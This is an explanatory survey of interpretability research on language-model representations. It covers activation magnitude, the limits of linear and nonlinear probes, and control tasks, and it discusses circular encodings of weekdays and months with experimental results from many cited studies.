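Recent experiments show that real language models are sensitive to the length of their activation vectors. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed the activations in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small open language model. They either rotated each vector in a random direction or lengthened or shortened it, moving it the same distance in both cases. At a distance of 5, about a quarter of a typical vector's length, rotation raised the model's prediction loss by 3.76 and rescaling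 raised it by 0.70. But rescaling did more harm on a test of subject-verb agreement ("the dogs run" against "the dogs runs"), where it lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9%.

Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly different functions. They found the same pattern in a larger Pythia model but a different one in models that use RMSNorm, as most recent designs do. The result also doesn't establish a magnitude code, because rescaling the whole vector can disrupt a computation even if no feature is stored in the vector's length. And a random rotation in 1,024 dimensions may miss the few directions that matter for agreement. Stronger evidence for a magnitude code would be that changing the length of one part of the activation changes one feature in a predictable way, as it did in the BlueDot network.

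A large difference in vector length does not necessarily encode information about the text. In GPT-2 models, the first token's vector is close to ten times as long as the others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that versions of these models can run with LayerNorm removed, and that the first token's vector is then about as long as the rest. The modified models therefore work without the extra length, though it may still have a function in the originals.

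Nobody appears to have found an onion code in a transformer language model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* mentions onion-like codes in "reduced-scale LLMs", but it cites the GRU study by Csordás and colleagues, who state that they did not test transformers. A September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists the onion code only for a GRU.

Onion codes may be less common in transformers than in GRUs. A GRU has to fit the whole sequence into one state, while a transformer keeps a separate stream for each token and can use attention to go back to any of them. It has less need to store nine tokens in one vector, and decoding them one after another within a single pass would take up layers for each token. Csordás and colleagues argue the opposite, that large language models also have reason to compress because they track an enormous number of features in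 a comparatively small residual stream. This compression would probably produce shallow codes like BlueDot's, with two features on one axis, because a single MLP layer can decode them. Adding the squares of a few components to a linear probe would be enough to detect such a code, if labels for the feature are available.

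## Untrained networks: why a stronger probe does not settle the question

When a linear probe fails on a code like the one in the BlueDot network, researchers can try a probe that does more computation. But a strong enough probe can succeed on almost any network, even one whose weights are still random, so its success is not evidence of what the network has learned. Li and colleagues could set this concern aside for Othello-GPT because their nonlinear probes did badly on an untrained network. In other experiments, probes have succeeded on untrained networks.

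### Fitting an algorithm to a network that cannot do the task

Interventions test whether a network uses what a probe finds in it. Causal abstraction formalizes this test. A researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task, with intermediate variables, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined how much this check proves when the matching part can be any function of the activations.

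One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "Maya and Tom found a key. Tom gave it to", where the answer is "Maya". The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or the person named second, and it answers with the other name. Now take another prompt, "Lena and Omar found a map. Lena gave it to". Copying the variable's value from this prompt into the algorithm's run on the first prompt makes the giver the person named first, so the answer changes from "Maya" to "Tom". The network's answer should change in the same way after the matching edit:

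$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}}) + P\,(\phi(h_{\text{source}}) - \phi(h_{\text{base}}))\big)$$

The alignment map $\phi$ rewrites an activation as an equally long list of numbers, and $\phi^{-1}$ reverses this. $P$ selects the entries that stand for the variable, and the edit replaces their values with those from the other prompt. If $\phi$ changes nothing, the edit is ordinary patching of some entries, and if $\phi$ is a rotation, it is patching along chosen directions. Researchers train $\phi$ so that the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's. The interchange-intervention accuracy is how often they match on new pairs of prompts.

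Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network perfectly, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
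- The network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that if every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input. Then $\phi$ can work out any variable of any algorithm from the activation, even if the network itself never computes that variable. If every output has an activation that leads to it, $\phi^{-1}$ can convert the swapped variables into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

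A perfect map that exists in theory might be impossible to find by training, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. Their first network was a small MLP that takes two pairs of vectors and decides whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the fit to an algorithm that checks each pair separately was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. That difference could be read as evidence of where the network keeps its intermediate results, but it disappeared with nonlinear maps. The most complex map also reached over 80% on an MLP with random weights. One algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small for it.

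They then ran the name task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, editing a middle layer. In models with random weights, nonlinear maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% at every size. The two smallest models fail the task even after full training. The maps still fitted the algorithm to them, but less well than before training.

An untrained model that cannot name the right person has no variable for the giver that it uses to answer, so the missing computation must have come from the map. During training, the map learned to extract the sentence's structure from the activations and produce new activations that the random later layers happen to turn into the right name. These experiments address a case the theorem doesn't cover, since it assumes a network that solves the task.

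### The dilemma and the replies to it

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss codes like the onion in the small GRUs, but if they allow any map, they can fit nearly any algorithm to nearly any network. They have no principled rule for how much complexity to accept in exchange for a better fit.

One reply is to require that the map generalise. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find a perfect map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on prompts with some names and tested them on prompts with others, accuracy was low, so the maps had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for the giver. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this, because the maps did work on new prompts that reused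 the training names. Testing on new names can therefore rule out maps that have not found the algorithm's variable, but a map that passes may still be performing part of the computation itself.

Another reply is to compare each map's accuracy with the model's during training. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map fits almost perfectly from the random starting weights onward, so its accuracy doesn't show when the model learns the task. The linear map's accuracy rises roughly along with the model's. This makes the linear map look like the better instrument, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formalize this intuition. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

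They advise choosing the map case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to believe the features are linear. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model would be a sensible minimum. If the map fits the untrained copy equally well, its fit to the trained model is no evidence that the model has learned the algorithm.

### Control tasks

Researchers who train probes have argued about this trade-off for longer. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself, using what they called a control task. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, give a version for words. Suppose the real task is to tell from an activation whether a verb is in the past tense. For the control task, the researcher gives every word form a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "walked" might always be a 1 and "jumped" always a 0. The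 labels have no pattern, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. With made-up numbers:

| Probe | Accuracy on tense | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| MLP | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The MLP probe is three points more accurate than the linear probe on tense, but it is also much better at memorising, so its selectivity is 22 points lower. Li and Subramani call this difference (−22) the linear separability gap. A negative gap suggests that the extra accuracy came from the probe's capacity rather than from a nonlinear code in the model.

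The control task does not prove that the code is linear, though. If a model stored tense nonlinearly, any probe strong enough to read it would probably also be good at memorising, and its high accuracy on the control task would count against it. The method also needs items that recur in both the training and the test data, as words do. Whole conversations rarely repeat, so memorising them would not help a probe on the test set.

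### Linear probes succeed on random networks too

The problem remains even with only linear probes, because a random network can supply the nonlinear computation that the probes lack. Each neuron in an untrained MLP computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In the two-bit example from the first section, a linear probe could very likely compute the XOR from a few dozen ReLU neurons with random weights.

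Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measured how many neurons this takes in a simple case. They drew random points in a square, turned each point's two coordinates into 256 numbers with random cosine functions, and passed the result through an MLP with random weights. They then fit a linear probe to recover the coordinates from the MLP's output. The probe's $R^2$, the share of variance in the coordinates that its predictions explain, rose with the network's width. At a width of about 100, which is narrower than the residual streams of language models, it was close to 1, as high as in a network trained on the task.

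Their remedy is to run the prediction backward as well. If the coordinates $z$ are what the network mainly represents, then a linear function of $z$ should predict most of the activation $f(x)$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\|^2}$$

In a random network, the coordinates can be perfectly readable and still account for little of the activation, since most of its variation is along directions that the probe ignores. At a width of 1,024, the two scores came apart:

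| Network | Coordinates from activation ($R^2$) | Activation from coordinates ($R^2_{\text{rev}}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained to report the coordinates | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained likewise, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Kutluozen and colleagues also tested image models, mainly DINOv3, on drawn scenes with known positions for four people and two animals, twelve numbers in all. A linear probe on DINOv3's 768-number summary of a scene recovered the positions with an $R^2$ of 0.88. On the same model with random weights, the probe reached 0.33, or 0.66 after they tuned its penalty on large weights. In the backward direction, the trained model scored 0.18 and the random one 0.02. At this size, random features did not match learned ones even on the ordinary test, but the backward test separated the two more sharply. The ratio of trained to random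 scores was about ten on the backward test and 1.4 on the ordinary one.

A backward score of 0.18 is far from 1, but this need not count against the model. The twelve positions are only part of what a picture contains, so most of the activation should vary with other things. Larger versions of DINOv3 had better ordinary probe scores but lower backward scores, perhaps because they represent more. On two standard sets of test images, training lowered the backward score. Kutluozen and colleagues add that the test underrates features in superposition or on curved surfaces. The test would therefore be a poor way to look for a single feature such as deception in a language model, where even a perfectly linear feature would explain very little of the variance. Comparing the ordinary probe with one trained on a copy of the model with random weights does not have this weakness.

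### Quantities that a model holds but does not use

A probe can also succeed on a trained model, beat the untrained copy, and still pick out something that plays no part in the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found such a case in small transformers that they trained to extract digits. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, and the model must output the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

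$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N=47$, $B=5$ and $D=1$, the power $B^D$ is 5, the quotient $N/B^D$ is 9.4, which rounds down to 9, and the remainder when 9 is divided by 5 is 4. This is the middle digit of 142, which is 47 written in base 5. Three ten-layer transformers averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base not seen in training.

The formula suggests a sequence of steps, and linear probes seemed to recover their results. From the residual stream of the token for $D$, probes predicted $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient with 0.96. The answer became readable late, in the residual streams of the output tokens, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. A linear prediction from $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient, so simple correlations with the input alone do not explain the probes' accuracy. Some of these quantities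 were nearly as readable in the untrained networks, but training did improve the predictions.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output tokens take from the $D$ token. They replaced everything that attention carries from the $D$ token to the output tokens with the corresponding vectors from another prompt. If attention carried the quotient along this route, vectors from a prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ should change the answer. With a different $N$ or a different $B$, the models gave the original answer every time. With a different $D$, they gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output tokens used the $D$ token only to determine which digit to report, although its stream also contained the quotient.

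A search for the attention connections that matter supported the same conclusion. With about a fifth of the connections left in place, the models still got 93.40% right, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output tokens by mostly separate routes. The experiment rules out the explanation that the probes had made most plausible, in which the $D$ token computes the quotient and passes it on. It does not show how the output tokens combine $N$, $B$ and $D$, which might involve computing a quotient there.

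Full-sized language models also encode a number's value at tokens where it has little effect on the answer. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B addition questions. In LLaMA-2-7B, linear probes could read the first number's value at every later token. But in Mistral-7B, patching a question's tokens had much effect on the sum only at the digits and the last token.

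### How much nonlinear probes add in practice

Strong probes can produce spurious results, and in most ordinary tests they have found little that linear probes miss. Li and Subramani probed 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, in six languages. In one task the probes identified a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense), and in the other its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Linear probes identified English inflections with an accuracy above 0.9 at nearly every layer, which left little room for MLP probes to improve. The linear separability gap was mostly near zero or negative for both tasks. For Russian inflections, halfway through Qwen2.5-7B, switching from a linear probe to an MLP probe raised accuracy from 0.976 to 0.981 but lowered selectivity from 0.670 to 0.591.

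Turkish was the exception, with a positive gap for several models, especially for dictionary forms. Halfway through Qwen2.5-7B, the MLP probe identified the Turkish dictionary form 64% of the time and the linear probe 88%. The MLP probe had the higher selectivity (0.128 against 0.003) only because it trailed the linear probe by even more on the random labels, at about 51% against 88%. This is hardly evidence of a nonlinear code, since the MLP probe was worse at both tasks. Turkish was also the smallest of the six datasets, so the MLP probe may have had too few examples.

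For number values, Zhu and colleagues found no clear advantage for MLP probes with 256 hidden neurons. The linear probes' predictions had correlations close to 1 with the true values, yet on every layer they came within 1% of the number less than half the time. Both results can hold because the probes predicted the logarithm of numbers with two to ten digits, a range of about 30 in base 2. An error of 0.1 on that scale hardly affects the correlation but changes the number by 7%. Zhu and colleagues considered whether the exact value might be encoded nonlinearly. Their MLP results don't support this, although a general-purpose probe can also fail to find a code that is there, as one did with the onion.

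Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, looked for spatial relations in the text side of models that connect images with text. They trained a probe to name the relation in a caption, then changed one relation, say from "on" to "beneath", and checked whether the probe named the new one. The score is the probe's accuracy minus the 1/16 expected from guessing. On the final summary vector of CLIP, which matches captions to images, a linear probe scored 0.066 and an MLP probe with two hidden layers scored 0.086. A linear probe on word counts, without CLIP, scored 0.359.

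Reading a different vector helped. At the tokens of the relation word, a linear probe scored 0.930 out of a possible 0.938. This shows that the information got lost on the way to the summary vector, but not that CLIP understands who is on top of what, because the score mostly reflects the identity of the word. The captions had up to five sentences, and keeping only the edited sentence raised the linear probe's score on the summary vector to 0.487, so Garg and Shani attribute part of the loss to compression.

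These studies cover inflections, number sizes and words for spatial relations, all fairly simple properties that the text states more or less openly. They show that nonlinear codes are not so common that every search finds them. They are weaker evidence about properties a model has to infer, such as the colour of an Othello disc, where the choice of probe and labels made a large difference.

### Which nonlinear probes are principled?

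If a linear probe is sometimes too weak and an MLP probe is hard to trust, there may be a justified choice in between. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive one from a thought experiment. Suppose two language models give identical scores to every next word on every input. Each model computes these scores linearly from its last activation. Lee and Kondor prove that the last activations of the two models must then be related by

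$$h' = Ah + b$$

with an invertible matrix $A$, as long as the activations and the output weights use all the available dimensions. The choice of coordinates is therefore arbitrary, because nothing in the models' behaviour depends on it. If a kind of probe can read a property in one model, the same kind of probe should be able to read it in the other.

Lee and Kondor's second requirement is that the probes be simple. Adding two permitted probes, or rescaling one, must give another permitted probe, and a fixed, finite number of weights must be enough to specify any one of them. They prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements. Degree 1 gives the linear probe. Degree 2 adds squares of the activation's entries and products of pairs of entries, which is enough to compute an XOR. In a test with two bits embedded in 64 dimensions, a linear probe for "the bits are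 equal" scored 0.501 and a quadratic probe scored 1.000.

A full quadratic probe is large. For an activation with 4,096 entries it has about 8.4 million weights. Lee and Kondor therefore recommend a reduced form that multiplies two weighted sums and adds a third, which takes about 12,300:

$$f(h) = \alpha\,(v_1 \cdot h + b_1)(v_2 \cdot h + b_2) + w \cdot h + c$$

Three kinds of probe were compared on subject-verb agreement in three Pythia models. Linear probes first extracted grammatical features at a subject and at a verb, and the probe being tested then predicted from these features whether the two agreed. Its score was the probability that it ranked a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one. The linear probe scored 0.73 to 0.76 and the reduced quadratic probe 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic probe scored 0.82 to 0.87 because it overfitted the training data.

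The quadratic probe's good result is not evidence of anything nonlinear in Pythia. The subjects and verbs came from different sentences, so the models could not have computed whether each pair agreed, and the probe computed it instead. Restricting probes to polynomials limits how much they can compute, but control tasks and interventions are still needed.

The derivation also has limits. The symmetry holds exactly only for the last activation, and Lee and Kondor leave open what replaces it in the middle layers, where researchers place most probes. An MLP probe with a fixed number of neurons would also pass the coordinate test, because its first layer can absorb any change of the form $Ah + b$. It fails only the simplicity requirement, because the sum of two such probes has twice as many neurons. The case against MLP probes is therefore about their capacity, which control tasks also measure.

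The researcher also has to choose the polynomial's degree. Degree 2 would have been enough for disc colour in Othello and for the country feature in the BlueDot network, but not for the clock in the first section, where the task was to separate odd hours from even ones. Around a circle, a polynomial of degree $k$ changes sign at most $2k$ times, and twelve alternating hours require twelve changes, so the lowest degree that works is 6. Lee and Kondor confirmed the pattern for degrees 2 to 8. In each case, a probe of the required degree scored at least 0.985, while a probe one degree lower did no better than chance.

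## Days of the week: a concept stored in two dimensions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found a real counterpart to the clock in the first section. In the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open language models, the days of the week lie in order around one circle and the months around another. They took this as evidence against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which nearly every feature has its own direction. Each circle lies in a plane, so linear tools can still detect it, but a single direction captures only part of it.

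### What makes a feature two-dimensional?

Two unrelated features also span a plane, so finding a plane proves little. Engels and colleagues therefore ask whether a feature comes apart into simpler ones. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a vector $f$ to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of $f$ splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet at least one of two conditions. One is that the parts are independent:

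$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

The other condition is that the inputs fall into two non-overlapping groups, and $b$ is always zero in one of them. A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is an irreducible multidimensional feature.

Latitude and longitude are the paper's example of independent parts. Dog breeds, with one direction per breed, meet the other condition, because a text about a poodle has the value zero along the beagle direction. A circle meets neither condition. Its horizontal coordinate limits the vertical one to two values, so the two are not independent, and rotating the circle does not change this. A straight line crosses a circle at at most two points, so no rotation gives a large group of inputs the value zero.

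Since real activations are noisy, Engels and colleagues replaced the conditions with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. A circle should have a high separability index, which despite the name means it is hard to separate, and a low mixture index.

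Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for such features without labels. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many latents that point to different places on it, rather than two that span its plane, because its latents cannot be negative and the sparsity penalty discourages using several at once. Neighbouring latents have similar directions, so the researchers grouped latents by similarity, rebuilt each activation from one group alone, and plotted the results along the axes on which they varied most.

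In layer 7 of GPT-2, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Ranked by the two scores combined, days came 9th among all the groups, years 15th and months 28th. In layer 8 of Mistral, they inspected about 2,000 groups and again found days and months, but nothing else that was both easy to interpret and clearly irreducible. The word "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They could not tell whether interpretable, irreducible features are rare or their method misses most of them.

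### Reading the day from a circle

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, neighboring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. With Monday at zero degrees and a radius of 1, a readout along Monday's direction gives the cosine of a day's angle, and a readout along the perpendicular direction gives the sine.

| Day | Angle | Readout toward Monday | Readout at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
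| Monday | 0.0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The readout toward Monday gives the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The readout at right angles to it gives each day a different value, but in the order Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday. Tuesday and Wednesday are only 0.19 apart on this readout but 0.87 apart in the plane, so a little noise would mix them up on the readout but not in the plane.

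Together, the two readouts identify every day. Only Sunday gives 0.62 and −0.78. A linear probe with one output per day does the same thing in one step. If the readouts are $x$ and $y$, its score for the day at angle $\theta_k$ is

$$s_k = x\cos\theta_k + y\sin\theta_k$$

which is highest for the correct day. Each score is a weighted sum of the activation. The circle therefore escapes tools that look for one direction per concept, but it does not escape linear readouts in general. A researcher who deleted the Monday direction to make a model forget the day would leave the other coordinate in place, and with it most of the information.

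*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families also store numbers as sine and cosine pairs with many different periods. Each pair is called a Fourier feature, and the weekday circle has the same form with a period of seven. Their probe scores each number from 0 to 999 with a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the weights must follow sine waves from one number to the next. In most of the models and layers they tested, the probe identified the exact number over 90% of the time, even for numbers missing from its training data. The linear probes of Zhu and colleagues, which read a number's size along a single direction, were much less exact. Those probes had to cover far larger numbers, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that they were limited by their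 choice of outputs rather than by being linear.

### Changing the day

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

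They then edited the activation at the token for the starting day. They projected the activations onto the five directions of greatest variation and trained a linear probe to map the result onto the circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts, so the plane was the only part of that activation that still held information about the day. If the model uses the plane, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

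In the early layers of both models, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score was on average 2.58 higher than the old one's, which makes the new answer about 13 times as probable. With the SAE's plane, the difference was 2.01, or about 7 times as probable. But the SAE's plane was more stable across layers. When Engels and colleagues used it two layers earlier, the difference was 2.32, while the plane from the layer-8 probe had no effect. The edits lost their effect around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token.

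Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral. The answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle stores the day. These experiments show that the position in the plane is enough to determine which day the model starts from. They don't show whether the model then adds two days by rotating that position around the circle, which the next section covers.

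### Why circles form

GPT-2 has the circles without being able to do the arithmetic, so calculation is probably not the only reason they form. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are how often each occurs at all, their association is roughly

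$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Simple word-vector models such as word2vec learn the strongest patterns in this table, its leading eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January is associated with February about as strongly as June is with July. The eigenvectors of any table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves, and one sine and cosine pair traces a circle.

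The same calculation is short for seven days. Suppose the association is 1 for a day with itself, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for days one, two and three apart. If $C(d)$ is the association at a distance of $d$ days around the week, the strength of the wave that repeats $n$ times a week is

$$\lambda_n = \sum_{d=0}^{6} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi n d}{7}$$

This gives strengths of 1.43 for the wave that repeats once a week, 0.32 for twice and 0.25 for three times. The size of each circle grows with the square root of its strength, so the once-a-week circle is about twice as large as the next. A two-dimensional plot mostly shows that circle, and the faster waves add smaller variations in other dimensions.

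Karkada and colleagues proved this for word vectors and found that the activations of large language models match the predictions well. When they deleted all the associations between months, the months still formed a circle in word vectors of 1,000 dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and enough such words fix each month's place in the year.

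*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) explains the circle as a by-product of compression. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress a list of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. The months formed a circle, and a linear decoder could recover them with an $R^2$ of 0.98. In the superposition experiments of the first section, overlap between features was noise that a ReLU had to remove. Here the overlap helps, because it lets "December" count as evidence for "Christmas", and the two words tend to occur together. When they gave the network more dimensions, the months moved toward right angles to one another and the circle faded.

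But circles also form when the data contain no such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained another network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and showed it each pair of numbers only once. It still learned sines and cosines of the numbers, because it needed them to compute the answer. The network was 94% accurate with only these values and 3% accurate without them. So two circles can look alike in a plot even if one comes from word statistics and the other from a calculation. To tell them apart, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the items occur together in the data.

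### Distance along a curve

A representation manifold is a curve or surface that activations trace out as a concept's value changes. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the days of the week with the number of days between them. Its basic hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in activation space and that nearby values have nearby directions. Under this hypothesis, values that form a loop have directions that also form a loop.

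A further hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the directions depends only on the distance $d$ between the values:

$$\text{CosSim} = g(d^2), \qquad g'(0) < 0$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two directions is $2 - 2\,\text{CosSim}$. When $d$ is small, this is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$, so a short step along the curve has length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$. These steps add up, so length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, even where the straight-line distance between two activations would be misleading. Modell and colleagues tested this on dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model and found a correlation of 0.97 between estimated curve length and calendar distance. For years in GPT-2, the relationship held only after they switched to a logarithmic scale that spreads recent years further apart.

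They also plotted Engels and colleagues' Mistral circles in three dimensions and found that both weave up and down through the third. The ripples that Karkada and colleagues predict would look like this. Modell and colleagues suggest that the bending is useful because a curve that occupies more dimensions allows more linear readouts. On a flat circle, no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. If all three waves in the weekday example are present, the seven days span six dimensions, and a linear readout can pick out any set of days, such as the days with a gym class. The two-dimensional plane therefore holds the largest part of the representation, but not all of it.

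### A ring or seven points?

The hypotheses of Modell and colleagues do not require a continuous ring. A feature with seven values gives seven points, and the researcher adds any curve through them. This leaves open whether anything in the model corresponds to the space between Monday and Tuesday.

Engels and colleagues suggested that the circle of days might represent time continuously. They had some evidence for this in layer 30 of Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly toward Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly toward Wednesday.

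In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found smooth changes when they steered along the circle. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and another through the model's seven average output distributions. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99.

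When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation along its curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved it along a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. On an ideal circle, the line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, where no day is much closer than the others. The outputs strayed from the output curve by an average of 0.34 along the curved path and 0.93 along the straight one. The researchers also searched for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve, and these activations followed the activation curve much more closely than a straight line does.

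They suggest that fitting curves to natural activations could limit the overly flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues warned about. But the seven averages fix each curve at only seven points. The experiment shows that the two curves agree between those points, but it doesn't show that the model ever produces the intermediate activations or outputs on ordinary text.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, directly tested activations between those for each day. They built the same kind of curve at layer 2, for the weekday token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and measured the effect in layer 28 at the end of the sentence. As they moved the activation along the curve in equal steps, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

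They also computed the Jacobian, which measures how much each entry of the later activation changes per small change in each entry of the earlier one. Earlier studies had found that activations from real text tend to lie where such changes have little effect. The overall size of the Jacobian, or sensitivity, had seven minima, one at each day, and these low regions stretched toward the centre and outward past the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

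| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Toward or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect is large along the ring and small in other directions, and in GPT-2 XL it appears only along the ring. Part of it comes from the scores of the weekday names, although seven peaks remained when Gupta and colleagues left those words out. They concede that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of natural activations. A model that tells seven names apart must switch between them somewhere, so steps alone do not prove that the points in between are meaningless.

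They also searched for inputs whose activations would fall in the gaps between days. One test used sentences that give a clock time and a day. If the angle encoded time continuously, an activation for late Monday night should lie about halfway to Tuesday, about 26 degrees from Monday's centre. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The shifts were in the expected direction, as Engels and colleagues had found, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

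The model stores the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday plane. Gupta and colleagues showed this by steering the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering within the plane, up to halfway to the next day, changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. Steering equally far along an early-to-late direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

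The gaps could also represent uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the sentences favoured each day. As the balance became more even, the activations moved toward the centre by 21% to 27% but stayed near the spoke of one day or the other. An average over all the evenly balanced sentences would have landed between the spokes, where there were few individual activations. The pattern is clear for days two or three apart, but for neighbouring days the two groups lie too close together to separate cleanly.

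In ordinary text, the words before a day's name mostly shift the activations for all seven days together, without rotating them around the ring. In almost 50,000 web excerpts ending in a day of the week, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days, so there seemed to be no gaps between the days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared.

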